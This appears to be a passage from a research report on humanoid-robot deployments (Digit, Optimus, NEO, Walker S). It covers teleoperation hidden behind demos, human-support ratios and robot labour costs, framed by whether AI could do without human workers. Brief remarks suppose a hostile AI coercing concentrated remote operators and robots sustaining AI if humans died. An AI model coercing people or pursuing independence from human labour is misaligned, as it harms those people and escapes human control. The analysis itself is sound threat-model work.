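Agility Robotics, the American maker of the two-legged humanoid Digit, has come closer to a commercial deployment. The logistics company GXO piloted Digit in 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024. The robots work in a warehouse at Flowery Branch, Georgia, that handles orders for the clothing brand Spanx. GXO pays for the robots as a service, which includes the software that manages them. Agility Robotics claimed to be the first company with humanoids earning revenue at a customer's site.

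GXO kept the robots after the pilot and is paying to use them, but it may owe the same amount regardless of how much work they do.

Digit takes totes, the plastic bins that hold goods, from mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. As at BMW, the humanoid fills a gap between two machines. Digit has since learned to stack totes on the floor as well. Agility presents this as evidence that Digit is a general-purpose machine, but the evidence is fairly weak because both tasks involve moving the same kind of box.

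The operation began small. Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics* quoted a description of the warehouse's robots as a "small fleet". Goldman (2024) reported that in July 2024 Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was still working out where best to place the handful of Digits then available.

Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 totes (*Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*, 2025). Spread over the seventeen months since the agreement, that is about 270 totes per weekday for the whole fleet. A person moving one tote a minute, an assumed pace, would need four and a half hours to move 270. The average doesn't measure the robots' speed, because they may have worked on only some of those days, but it does show how little work a six-figure total can represent.

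Agility argued that the tote milestone established a clear return on investment for customers. Its announcement didn't include the figures needed to show that, which are the number of robots, their hours, their speed and the cost of supporting them. GXO's move from a pilot to a contract is better evidence than the tote count. A renewal would be better still, because GXO would be basing that decision on several years of its own results.

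### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla plans to build its humanoid, Optimus, in far larger numbers. It designed its production line in Fremont, California, to build a million robots a year, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, has a long-term target of 10 million a year for a second factory in Texas. Musk wants Fremont to reach 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That weekly output would exceed what all the world's makers shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

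Tesla has reported much more modest progress on the robots themselves. In October 2026 it announced that production had begun on the Fremont lines, in space used for the Model S and Model X until that spring. It called these its first production-quality robots, so the hundreds that outside counts included in 2025 shipments fell short of that standard. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) noted that the company gave neither the number built nor a sale price. Tesla's Texas factory was still under construction.

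Tesla will send the first Optimus robots off the line to an internal program called Optimus Academy, where they will practice tasks and record training data before the company gives them jobs in its own factories. Musk explained on the October earnings call that millions of Tesla cars send back driving data, but Optimus has no such fleet to learn from. He plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 robots in the academy, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

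At the target rate, Tesla could build the academy's robots in a week or less. That would be about as many humanoids as were shipped worldwide in 2025. A tracker that includes robots a maker keeps for itself could therefore show a total of that size doubling without any of the added robots doing factory work. The academy could still matter a great deal if it produces software that makes every later robot useful. The training results, such as how many new tasks a robot can do and how often it fails at them, would be the evidence for that.

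Musk said production would rise slowly at first and that the hands were the hardest part of the design. Tesla is also still working on the robots' reliability, service life and ability to handle open-ended tasks. He expects that work to take until the end of 2027, when Tesla plans its first deliveries to outside companies, for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock jobs. In October 2026, Tesla had not yet shown the newest version in public, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026).

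Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, although robotaxis and other projects share that money. Such spending is harder to fake than a target and is evidence of what Tesla believes about Optimus, but it doesn't show that the robot can do the work. Tesla says factory jobs will come after the academy, so Optimus does not yet meet any of the three conditions for a commercial deployment.

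### Walker S and the wider industry

The Chinese maker UBTECH builds its Walker S series mainly for car and electronics factories. In December, IT Home reported that UBTECH had raised its 2026 forecast for the series to 5,000 shipments. If UBTECH meets that forecast, Walker S shipments alone will exceed the roughly 4,000 humanoids that Counterpoint attributed to manufacturing and warehousing worldwide in the first half of the year. The goal is demanding, because Counterpoint's figures show that UBTECH shipped only about 4,200 humanoids of all kinds, including reception robots, in the first nine months.

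A shipment forecast doesn't show how much labor 5,000 Walker S robots could replace, because that also depends on how fast they work compared with people. At half a person's speed, they would do the work of 2,500 people on one shift, or 5,000 on two shifts if they needed no extra staff to supervise them. AgiBot, the largest maker, has put G-series robots to work with the electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson, where they load machines and help with assembly. IT Home describes their contribution to productivity as steadily improving but gives no figure.

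These cases fit Counterpoint's view in December 2026 that humanoids in factories and warehouses are still mostly proofs of concept. It expects growth there in the first half of 2027 to come from logistics companies, consumer electronics makers and suppliers to the car industry. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) likewise argues that Chinese makers have shown they can build robots in quantity, and that the next test is whether the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

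Robots may become part of daily work in shops before they do in factories. The Chinese maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan are putting robots in pharmacies, and IT Home reports that the project has moved from a pilot into the stores' daily operation. Pharmacies are a tough place to start because their products change often and they run around the clock, which exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. If the robots stay, Galbot will have achieved a lasting deployment, which Figure 02 did not, though fetching boxes of medicine is much simpler than maintaining a turbine.

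Toyota estimates that it might need 400,000 robots of all kinds from 2028, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), which cites Reuters. Most would be ordinary industrial equipment, and Toyota has not approved a budget. Inc. Russia, citing the Financial Times, adds that the total includes automated transport systems and replacements for machines already in use. The estimate is therefore not evidence of how many humanoids Toyota will use. In September 2026, however, some news outlets reported it as a plan for humanoids alone. Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Toyota planned to put 400,000 humanoids in its group's factories, about ten times as many as the world shipped in the first nine months of the year.

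### What a useful deployment report would contain

Figure AI and Agility have published more about working humanoids than most of their rivals, but large gaps remain. The table shows what the two companies and their customers have announced.

| Information | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at GXO |
|---|---|---|
| Robots on the job | two | a "small fleet" |
| Hours worked | about 1,250 | not given |
| Output | 90,000 parts | 100,000 totes |
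| Speed | target only | not given |
| Interventions | target only | not given |
| Breakdowns | weakest part named, no count | not given |
| Staff time spent on the robots | not given | not given |
| Workers on the task before and after | not given | not given |

The most informative rows of the table have the fewest entries. Suppose a robot runs for *h* hours at a speed *s*, where a worker's speed is 1, and people spend *a* hours watching, resetting and repairing it. The labor it saves is *s* × *h* − *a*. At Spartanburg, *h* was about 1,250. If the robot set the pace and a worker would have kept to the 84-second cycle, *s* was about 0.56, and the robot did 700 hours' worth of work. One engineer standing by for a little more than half of each shift would then have cancelled the saving. If the welding line set the pace, *s* was 1, and cancelling the saving would have taken one engineer present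 all the time. Only BMW and Figure AI know which case is closer to the truth.

A useful report would give *s* as the robot's measured speed compared with that of the person who used to do the task, and *h* as hours actually worked, separately from hours when the robot was switched on but waiting. For *a*, it would count the maker's engineers as well as the customer's staff. It would also give interventions per hour and the average running time between breakdowns for each month, to show whether the robot is improving, for example from needing help every ten minutes in its first month to once a shift in its sixth. Finally, it would count spare robots, because a job that needs one robot working, one charging and one under repair takes three, and anyone estimating jobs from shipments has to allow for that.

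The customer is the best source for the remaining information: how many people, including contractors, did the task before and after the robots arrived, and whether the customer renewed the contract and put more robots on the same task. This information would be most useful from a chip factory, a power plant or a data center, because a car plant and a clothing warehouse are outside the AI production stack, although both have many of the same gaps between machines.

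Staff time is also the easiest number to understate, because the people helping a robot can be elsewhere. A person wearing a headset in another city can make decisions for the robot or even control its movements, and a visitor to the factory floor would see only the robot.

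## Remote human operators behind robots shown as autonomous: Optimus and 1X's NEO

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance, often while wearing a virtual-reality (VR) headset that shows what the robot's cameras see. A teleoperated robot fails the removal test, even if it looks independent, because it stops working as soon as its operator does.

### Tesla's "We, Robot" event

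On October 10, 2024, Tesla invited investors, Wall Street analysts and fans to a movie studio lot near Los Angeles to see its planned robotaxi. Optimus prototypes walked in, danced, poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. It was the first time people outside Tesla could interact directly with the robots. Musk told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn.

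Tesla employees elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024). The robots had used AI to walk without outside control. One of these people said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready. "Overseen" could mean steering an arm throughout or stepping in when a guest did something unexpected.

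Musk did not mention the operators in his remarks on the webcast, and Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. Some guests found out by asking. When one asked the robot tending the bar about remote control, the reply was "Today, I am assisted by a human. I'm not yet fully autonomous," according to Entrepreneur's *'Not Yet Fully Autonomous'* (2024). The website Electrek also noticed a Tesla employee with a signaling device near each robot. Even so, the investor Gene Munster said the robots had "fooled" him.

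In October 2025 Musk described Optimus's movements in a martial arts video as "AI, not tele-operated", and he told investors that nobody had controlled the Optimus that did kung fu at a film premiere. Both claims may be true, but sparring moves don't require a robot to pick anything up. In December 2025, at a Tesla event in Miami, an Optimus that was handing out water bottles knocked some over, raised both hands toward its head and fell backward. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described unconfirmed online speculation that the robot was copying an operator who was taking off a headset.

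Tesla's 2024 event made Optimus look closer to doing useful work than it was. Two years later, the company still had not delivered a robot to an outside customer.

### NEO and its remote experts

1X, a Californian company, openly sells remote operation as a feature of its home robot, NEO. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, the company's launch announcement, promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from its first day. For chores NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert".

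On its product page, *NEO*, 1X writes that an expert can "remotely supervise" the robot while it learns. This understates the expert's role, because operators wearing Quest 3 headsets teleoperate the robot, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before its launch, the robot did none of the tasks autonomously (Fortune, 2025). SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that even with a person in control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

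The experts are 1X employees in the United States. They can connect only after the owner schedules a session and admits them by voice or phone. While an expert is connected, the lights around the robot's ears change color. 1X promises to blur people in the video and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with a phone and a VR headset.

An owner would therefore know when an expert was in control. Buyers will find it harder to learn how often this will happen, because 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous, according to the news site OODA Loop. 1X could tell them by publishing the share of chore time that its experts handle.

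1X expects to need fewer experts as its software improves. In January 2026 it introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and then turns the video into movements. In the company's demonstrations, NEO used the model to iron a shirt, open sliding doors and scrub a plate, but had trouble pouring. SMARTmania reports that the model takes twelve seconds to plan five seconds of movement. If the robot waits for each plan before moving, it stands still for more than two thirds of the time.

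NEO has been slow to reach customers. People reserved 10,000 robots within five days of the launch, though each reservation took only a refundable $200 deposit. Chief executive Bernt Børnich wrote in 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on April 30, that some customers would get their robots that year and others later. The first robots off the production line were going mostly to 1X employees to test at home. Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on November 3 in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Until many customers have NEOs at home, people outside 1X can't measure how often the robots need an expert.

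### Degrees of human involvement

Many robots fall between full teleoperation and full autonomy. The table lists five degrees of human involvement and what would happen to the work if the person left.

| Degree | What the person does | If the person left |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Moves the robot throughout the task | Work stops at once |
| Control of hard moments | Takes over when the software fails or meets something new | Work stops at the first hard moment |
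| Remote assistance | Answers the robot's questions or suggests a path, while the robot does the moving | Work stops when the robot needs an answer |
| Supervision of many robots | Watches a fleet and steps in rarely | Each robot works until something goes wrong |
| None | Nothing | Work continues until something breaks |

Waymo's driverless taxis use remote assistance. The amount of human control can also change during the day for a single robot. If NEO performs as 1X promises, it will open the front door without help and then fold laundry under a remote operator's direct control. A label such as "autonomous" is informative only if the maker specifies the task.

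The degree of operator control can also change as a robot learns a job. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) starts its factory robot, AIR, under an operator's control on every new task and records each run. It says its software typically learns the task within a month, after which the operator stays available for situations the robot hasn't seen before. A customer who visits two months after the robot starts a task might see nobody step in all day, but the work would still depend on the operator on call.

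### Why makers teleoperate robots

Makers also have good reason to teleoperate robots because they need training data. Few recordings pair what a robot senses with the right arm and finger movements. Teleoperation produces these pairs, since the robot's cameras and joint sensors record while a person moves it through the task. 1X trained the software of an earlier model, NEO Gamma, to predict the operator's next action from this sensor data. Once the predictions are good enough, the software can take the operator's place.

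When a 1X expert remotely operates NEO to fold laundry, the session also produces training data for the software. Homes are especially valuable sources of this data because each contains different objects in different places. Børnich has described a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to contribute data from their homes, although owners can refuse. Tesla has also used workers in motion-capture suits and VR headsets to train Optimus.

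Robot makers may be able to get training data without teleoperation. In September 2026, Figure AI published results for Helix 2.5, software that it had first trained on a large dataset of human behavior. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version with the same task training but without the human-behavior data. If recordings of people can replace much of the robot data, makers will need fewer operators for training, and they will find it harder to explain an operator in a demonstration as someone who is there to train the robot.

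Viewers who don't know that a robot is teleoperated may credit its software with the operator's judgment. Those who find out may dismiss the demonstration as a trick, although it shows that the robot's body can do the task when something capable controls it. That ability would matter a great deal if robot software improved suddenly. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described NEO as impressive hardware that still needs reliable autonomy. A few successful minutes don't show that the hands would last a year, though, and a failure is hard to interpret. NEO's slow trip to the fridge could have been due to its body or to the difficulty of steering a robot through a headset.

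### Human hours per robot-hour

The ratio of hours people spend supporting robots to hours the robots work captures most of what the word "autonomous" leaves out. Support includes operating the robots remotely, minding them in person, and resetting them after they get stuck.

If ten robots run for eight hours, with two remote operators and one minder working the whole time, the people work 24 hours and the robots work 80. That is 0.3 human hours per robot-hour.

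The operators' full shifts count even if they spend most of the day waiting. If they controlled the robots for only 4 of the 80 hours, the maker could truthfully advertise the robots as "95% autonomous", while the site still needed three people for every ten robots. At the Tesla event, the employees standing near the robots would have brought the ratio to about one person per robot, before counting anyone operating a robot from elsewhere.

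The labor saved in each robot-hour is *s*, the robot's speed compared with a worker's, minus the ratio. A robot that works at half a person's speed and needs 0.3 human hours for each hour it runs saves 0.2 hours of work in that hour. Figure AI's household trials give a rough idea of what the ratio might be with current software. If a remote operator redid every failed task, taking as long as the robot had taken to fail, there would be 44 repeats for every 100 attempts. The robots would run for 144 units of time and the operator would work for 44, a ratio of about 0.3. This leaves out the people who would have to notice the failures.

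The ratio matters because it determines how many people AI would still depend on. If robots working at a person's speed took over ten million jobs in the AI production stack, they would still need three million people to support them at a ratio of 0.3, or 100,000 at 0.01. Remote work would also let a company gather many of these people in a few offices, where a hostile AI might find them easier to coerce than miners and technicians spread around the world.

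A falling ratio of operators to robots doesn't always mean better software. Ten robots need at least one operator on duty even if they rarely need help, but a thousand robots can manage with fewer operators per robot because they seldom all get stuck at once. A fair comparison over time therefore uses fleets of similar size doing the same task.

Robot makers publish running hours more readily than support hours. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot* reports more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation but not the hours of human support they required. According to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), as of September 2026 no customer had published a robot project's purchase cost, effective working hours, human interventions and actual savings together. The article also reports that the Chinese maker Robotera needed half a year of adjustments to raise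 its robots' speed at a logistics center from about 100 parcels an hour to 1,200, the rate of a skilled worker, and that nobody has counted the hours of engineering support.

Worken, a measure AgiBot proposed in October 2026, multiplies the number of active robots by the hours each works autonomously and by its output compared with a benchmark, such as a human worker's (AgiBot, 2026). This is better than counting shipments because it leaves out robots in storage and hours under direct control, but it doesn't subtract the time of people standing by. In the example above, if the robots matched a person's output, the score would be 10 × 7.6 × 1, or 76, whether three or thirty people were watching them.

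### What outsiders can check

Without access to a company's staffing records, outsiders have to look for signs of hidden operators, and uncut video is the easiest to check. In November 2026, AgiBot livestreamed six robots working a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reported that they completed 1,730 tasks, or about one every five minutes per robot, and that 683 of these were greetings to customers. The robot that restocked shelves couldn't keep up. The cleaning robot came to a full trash can, wandered out of the store and never returned to its position. An edited clip would probably have left this out. The mistake is also weak evidence that nobody was steering the robot, because a person would probably have turned it around.

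Companies can make a slow robot look faster by speeding up the video. At four times normal speed, NEO's one-minute trip to the fridge would take 15 seconds. Viewers can judge the playback speed from something whose normal speed they know, such as a person walking past or water pouring from a tap.

The delay before a robot reacts can help show whether a remote operator is controlling it. An operator's response includes human reaction time and has to travel over a network, so a robot that reliably catches a slipping cup within a tenth of a second is almost certainly acting on its own. A slow reaction proves little, since software can be slow too. Disconnecting the robot from the network and repeating the task is a stronger check, although some autonomous robots would fail because they rely on computers elsewhere. Testing a robot with unfamiliar objects shows whether it has merely memorized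 a routine, but it doesn't expose an operator, who can handle such objects easily.

Job advertisements can show how many people a company needs to work with its robots. The American startup Dimensional, which bought 100 robot dogs and 50 humanoids, advertised in October 2026 for people to walk the dogs through San Francisco. Its founder said AI agents were still very bad at controlling hardware. An advertisement alone doesn't show whether operators are collecting training data or helping robots do paid work, so the number of operators hired matters most once a company has robots at customers' sites.

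The best evidence comes from trials in which someone other than the maker picks the tasks, sees everyone who is helping and records every attempt. Figure AI's household trials used unfamiliar homes, but Figure AI ran them and reported the results itself. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* noted that independent experts had not yet reviewed them. Buyers have more reason to be strict. Embodied AI says an electronics manufacturer tested five other startups on handling cables and none met the manufacturer's targets, while Embodied AI's two-armed machine reached 98% reliability against a goal of 90%. The manufacturer set the test, but this account of it comes from Embodied AI.

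Disclosure rules could make some of this investigation unnecessary. Agility Robotics is helping to write ISO 25785-1, which it calls the first international safety standard for humanoids, and TR R15.108, an American technical report on robots that have to keep their balance. Both concern physical safety. Agility's newest robot already uses lights and sounds to warn people nearby how it is about to move, and a standard could require a similar signal whenever a person takes control. That signal would inform people in the same room, but people watching a video or reading a sales figure would still need the maker to publish its operators' hours. An opinion piece in The Robot Report, a trade publication, urged 1X to be open about remote control and to sell NEO as a body for remote workers.

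## What an hour of robot work costs against a worker's wage

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, imagines a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. He calculates that it could pay for itself in six weeks. His calculation leaves out the wages of the people who operate and mind the robots, which can make a robot more expensive than the worker it replaces.

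The savings equal the robot's price after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of round-the-clock work. A robot on that schedule covers about four full-time jobs. If it replaced one person working 40 hours a week, the payback would still take only 25 weeks.

To pay for itself that quickly, the robot has to match a person's speed, never stop to charge or break down, and need no supervision. It also has to cost nothing to install and have work to do at all hours. The calculation leaves out electricity and the computing for the AI in control. Binder considers the computing hard to price but expects it to become far cheaper than human thinking. He is writing about a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Such an AI would need little supervision, so that assumption is reasonable for his purpose but not for the robots on sale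 now.

### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a person does in an hour. When a robot does that work, it costs

*C* = [*K* ÷ (*T* × *h*) + *m* ÷ *h* + *r* × *w*] ÷ *s*

*K* is the price of the robot plus the cost of fitting it into a workplace. *T* is how many years the robot lasts, *h* is its productive hours per year, and *m* is its yearly maintenance cost. *r* is the human hours spent supporting each robot-hour, *w* is the supervisor's hourly wage, and *s* is the robot's speed compared with a person's.

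Suppose the robot and its integration cost $60,000, and it lasts three years at 4,000 productive hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days. Maintenance costs $4,500 a year. The robot works at half a person's speed, which is slightly slower than Figure 02 was at BMW if the robot limited the pace there. These are round assumptions because customers have not published the real figures together.

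Purchase and integration then cost $5.00 per robot-hour, and maintenance costs $1.13. One $30-an-hour supervisor for every four robots adds $7.50, for a total of $13.63. Because the robot takes two hours to do what a person does in one, the cost per human-equivalent hour is about $27. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
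| None | $27 |
| One supervisor per robot | $72 |
| One supervisor per 20 robots | $15 |
| Robot works at a person's speed | $14 |
| Robot and integration are free | $17 |
| Robot lasts one year, then the buyer pays the full $60,000 again | $47 |
| Robot works 1,250 hours a year, about what Figure 02 logged in its whole trial | $54 |
| Robot needs a $500 repair every week | $38 |

With one supervisor per four robots, a robot saves less than $3 an hour compared with a $30-an-hour worker, and a small error in any assumption could erase that saving. The robot takes about two years and four months to pay for itself, and it wears out eight months later.

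While each supervisor looks after only a few robots, human hours per robot-hour and the robot's speed are more important to track than its purchase price. A free robot that shares a supervisor with three others costs more per hour of work than a $60,000 robot that shares one with nineteen. Once each supervisor looks after twenty robots, supervision makes up only a fifth of the cost, and purchase and integration make up about two thirds. From then on, the robot's price and working life matter most.

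### What makers charge

Prices are much easier to find than supervision ratios. The most detailed are in Unitree's prospectus (2026), which the company published before listing its shares. Directors are legally responsible for a prospectus's accuracy, so its figures deserve more trust than those given at a product launch, although the company was trying to attract investors. The table shows the humanoids Unitree sold. Average cost is their total cost divided by the number sold, and gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting their total cost.

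| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% in two years, mostly for reasons other than cheaper manufacturing. Unitree considers the five robots of 2023 a poor comparison, because humanoids were scarce then and it could charge high prices. Between 2024 and 2025 the average price dropped by 94,000 yuan while the average cost dropped by about 19,000, so about four fifths of the price drop came out of Unitree's gross profit per robot. Buyers were also getting a smaller machine, since the mid-sized G1 had replaced the full-size H1 as the main model, and Unitree cut prices in 2025 because it faced more competitors.

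In 2025, Unitree's humanoids sold for about $24,000 and cost about $9,000 to make. Spread over 12,000 hours, $9,000 is 75 cents an hour. Binder argues that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, and should therefore cost tens of thousands of dollars if made in similar volumes. Unitree's costs suggest that this estimate is not too optimistic, at least for a small humanoid. But Unitree sells mostly to researchers, teachers and developers, and a robot that can survive years of factory work may need stronger joints and better hands.

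Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* lists starting prices of 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) for the G1 and 29,900 yuan ($4,300) for the R1 Air, compared with $30,000 to over $130,000 for comparable foreign humanoids. Unitree's average price in 2025 was about twice the G1's starting price, so starting prices can be a poor guide to what buyers spend.

UBTECH, which builds robots for factories, appears to charge far more. A comparison of rivals in Unitree's prospectus gives UBTECH's 2025 revenue as 2.0 billion yuan, 41.1% of it from humanoids, and its sales as 1,079 full-size humanoids. That is about 760,000 yuan ($110,000) of humanoid revenue per robot. The revenue may include software, installation and other models, so this figure probably overstates the price of the robot alone. If it does include integration, using $110,000 instead of $60,000 in the formula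 raises the cost per human-equivalent hour from $27 to about $36. The cheapest humanoids get most of the attention, but those intended for factories may still be too expensive to beat a $30 wage at half speed.

Some prices also don't cover the cost of the service. UBTECH lost about 715 million yuan in 2025, excluding one-off items. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* reports a gross margin of 60% for Unitree's core businesses, while UBTECH's was 38%. 1X launched its home robot NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. A month's rent would pay for less than 17 hours of a remote expert's time at $30 an hour, with nothing left for the robot. Customers could get low prices for a while because investors were paying for part of the work.

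Prices can also fall because demand is weak. Unitree warns in its prospectus that short-term rental demand for robots may cool and that the resulting price competition could spread to robot makers. It is hard to tell such a slump from progress in manufacturing by looking at the price alone.

### Learning curves

The cost of making a product often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Economists call this a learning curve, and the percentage is the learning rate. At a rate of 20%, an item that cost $100 after the first thousand units would cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand. Companies making the first few thousand units can cut costs much faster than those already making millions, because each doubling takes far fewer units.

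Unitree's robot dogs provide the best data. Their average cost was about 21,500 yuan in 2023, 15,600 in 2024 and 13,100 in 2025, according to the company's prospectus. Total sales since the start of 2022 grew from about 5,500 at the end of 2023 to 35,700 at the end of 2025, including the 2,403 sold in 2022 that Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports. Total sales therefore doubled 2.7 times while the average cost fell by 39%, which gives a learning rate of about 17% per doubling.

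This estimate is rough. It leaves out dogs that Unitree sold before 2022, and if there were 3,000 of them the rate would be about 20%. The rate also fell from roughly 24% in the first year to 11% in the second. Much of that drop may come from changes in the mix of cheap consumer dogs and expensive industrial ones, which the company's averages combine.

The same calculation for humanoids gives only about 7%, because the total number sold doubled nearly four times between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 while the average cost fell by 23%. The estimate could be too low, since humanoids share parts with robot dogs and Unitree had already learned to make those parts cheaply. It could also be too high, because part of the fall came from selling smaller robots.

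If the total number of humanoids ever made doubled every six months, the cost of making one would halve in a little under two years at a learning rate of 17%, and in nearly five years at 7%. Two years of data from one company are not enough to tell which rate is closer to the true one.

*宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026) reports that Unitree's executives credited the fall in costs to better production processes, cheaper purchasing and making core parts such as motors in-house, which fits a learning curve. In 2025, materials rose from 73% to 82% of the cost of everything Unitree sold, while factory labor fell from 12% to 8%. Unitree attributes part of that change to selling more humanoids, which use more material. Further savings will have to come mostly from cheaper parts and raw materials, which depend partly on suppliers.

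A learning curve for hardware also applies to only part of the hourly cost. In the base case, halving the $60,000 for purchase and integration lowers the hourly cost from $27 to about $22. Supervision costs may also fall as software improves with more recordings of robots at work, but nobody has published enough data to estimate how fast.

### The same robot at different wages

A robot costs about the same in every country, but wages vary. The next table uses the robot from the base case and assumes that both the worker and the supervisor earn the local wage. The wages are round numbers chosen to cover the range from rich to poor countries.

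| Local hourly wage | Robot cost, one supervisor per 4 robots | Robot cost, one supervisor per 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $27 | $15 |
| $15 | $20 | $14 |
| $6 | $15 | $13 |
| $2 | $13 | $12 |

At a wage of $30 the robot is cheaper than the worker in both columns. At $15 it is cheaper only with the lighter supervision, and at $6 or $2 it is more expensive in both. The break-even wage, at which robot and worker cost the same, is the machine's own hourly cost ($6.13 here) divided by *s* − *r*, the net labor saved in each robot-hour. It is about $24.50 with one supervisor per four robots and about $13.60 with one per twenty. If *r* is as large as *s*, the robot requires as much labor as it saves, so it isn't cheaper at any wage.

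A robot working at half a person's speed, with one supervisor per twenty robots, would have to cost less than about $19,000 to buy and integrate to beat a $6 wage. Raising the original $60,000 robot to a person's speed would help almost as much, cutting its break-even wage to about $6.45.

*Myth* (2026), from RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts how new technologies displace old ones, claims that humanoid robots are "already approaching cost parity with human labor" across much of the global economy. It gives no price, wage or working hours to support this. Under the assumptions above, the claim is plausible for simple tasks in rich countries but far from true where people earn a few dollars an hour. The page also describes today's robots as clunky and at an early stage. Unitree, which has an incentive to describe the market favorably, wrote in its prospectus that most humanoids were still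 in testing and that none had reached large-scale commercial use in everyday settings.

Reliability is the main objection to the claim of near parity. Lee's worry about an elbow motor that wears out after a week matters even if the part is cheap. A weekly $500 repair lifts the base case well above $30, before counting idle time, the technician's travel or a spare robot. A robot that has been on the market for a year also cannot have a proven three-year working life. Makers could answer this objection by publishing how long their robots run between failures. A long warranty at a fixed price would be stronger evidence, because the maker would have to pay if the robots failed more often than it expected.

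RethinkX suggests that people can operate the robots remotely until the software improves. This would put robots to work sooner, but one operator per robot is the $72 case in the first table, so at American wages teleoperation moves the robot's cost further from parity with a worker's wage.

### Parity with people still in the loop

Companies could avoid that cost by hiring operators in poorer countries. If one operator earning $5 an hour controls each robot, and the robot works at half a person's speed, it costs about $22 per human-equivalent hour, less than a worker paid $30 an hour. The employer saves money, but each hour of the worker's job takes two hours of the operator's time.

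A domestic supervisor creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Each human-equivalent hour of robot work takes *r* ÷ *s* hours of human support, which is half an hour with one supervisor per four robots and six minutes with one per twenty. The robot with a quarter of a supervisor's time already costs less than a worker paid $30 an hour, even though it removes only half of the human work. Cost parity is therefore a different milestone from Cotra's production parity, which compares what machines could produce alone with what people could produce alone.

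Companies will also reach cost parity first on tasks that keep a robot busy. A robot that loads the same fixture 4,000 hours a year spreads the $60,000 over many hours of work. If a power plant needed a robot for only 100 hours of repairs a year, purchase and integration alone would cost $400 per human-equivalent hour. General-purpose robots could lower that cost by moving between many such jobs, but only if each move did not require paying for integration again. A car plant in a rich country could therefore replace its loaders profitably years before a mine in a poorer one replaced its repair crews, and AI depends on both kinds of workplace.

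AI could become self-sufficient even if an hour of robot work cost more than a worker's wage. If every human died, robots that cost $400 per hour of work would still be useful, provided that machines could make and repair enough of them. Binder estimates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow the growth of a fully automated economy. Cost parity is an early sign that the number of robots at work could grow quickly, because it gives companies a reason to build and install robots while people are still paying for them.

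Robot prices could also rise when growth begins. Binder expects that if AGI arrived, investors would compete for machinery and physical goods would at first become more expensive. A robot maker with a long order book could then raise its prices even as its costs fell. Rising prices and orders would therefore be a more worrying sign of rapid replacement than falling prices and many unsold robots.

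## Driverless taxis and trucks: Waymo and Aurora

Driving is the physical job with the longest public record of machines working without a human operator on board. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, carries passengers, and Aurora Innovation hauls freight. Regulators, a senator and investors have pressed both companies for numbers. Their answers show how many workers a vehicle still needs without a driver, and how quickly driverless vehicles spread once they work.

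### Waymo's growth

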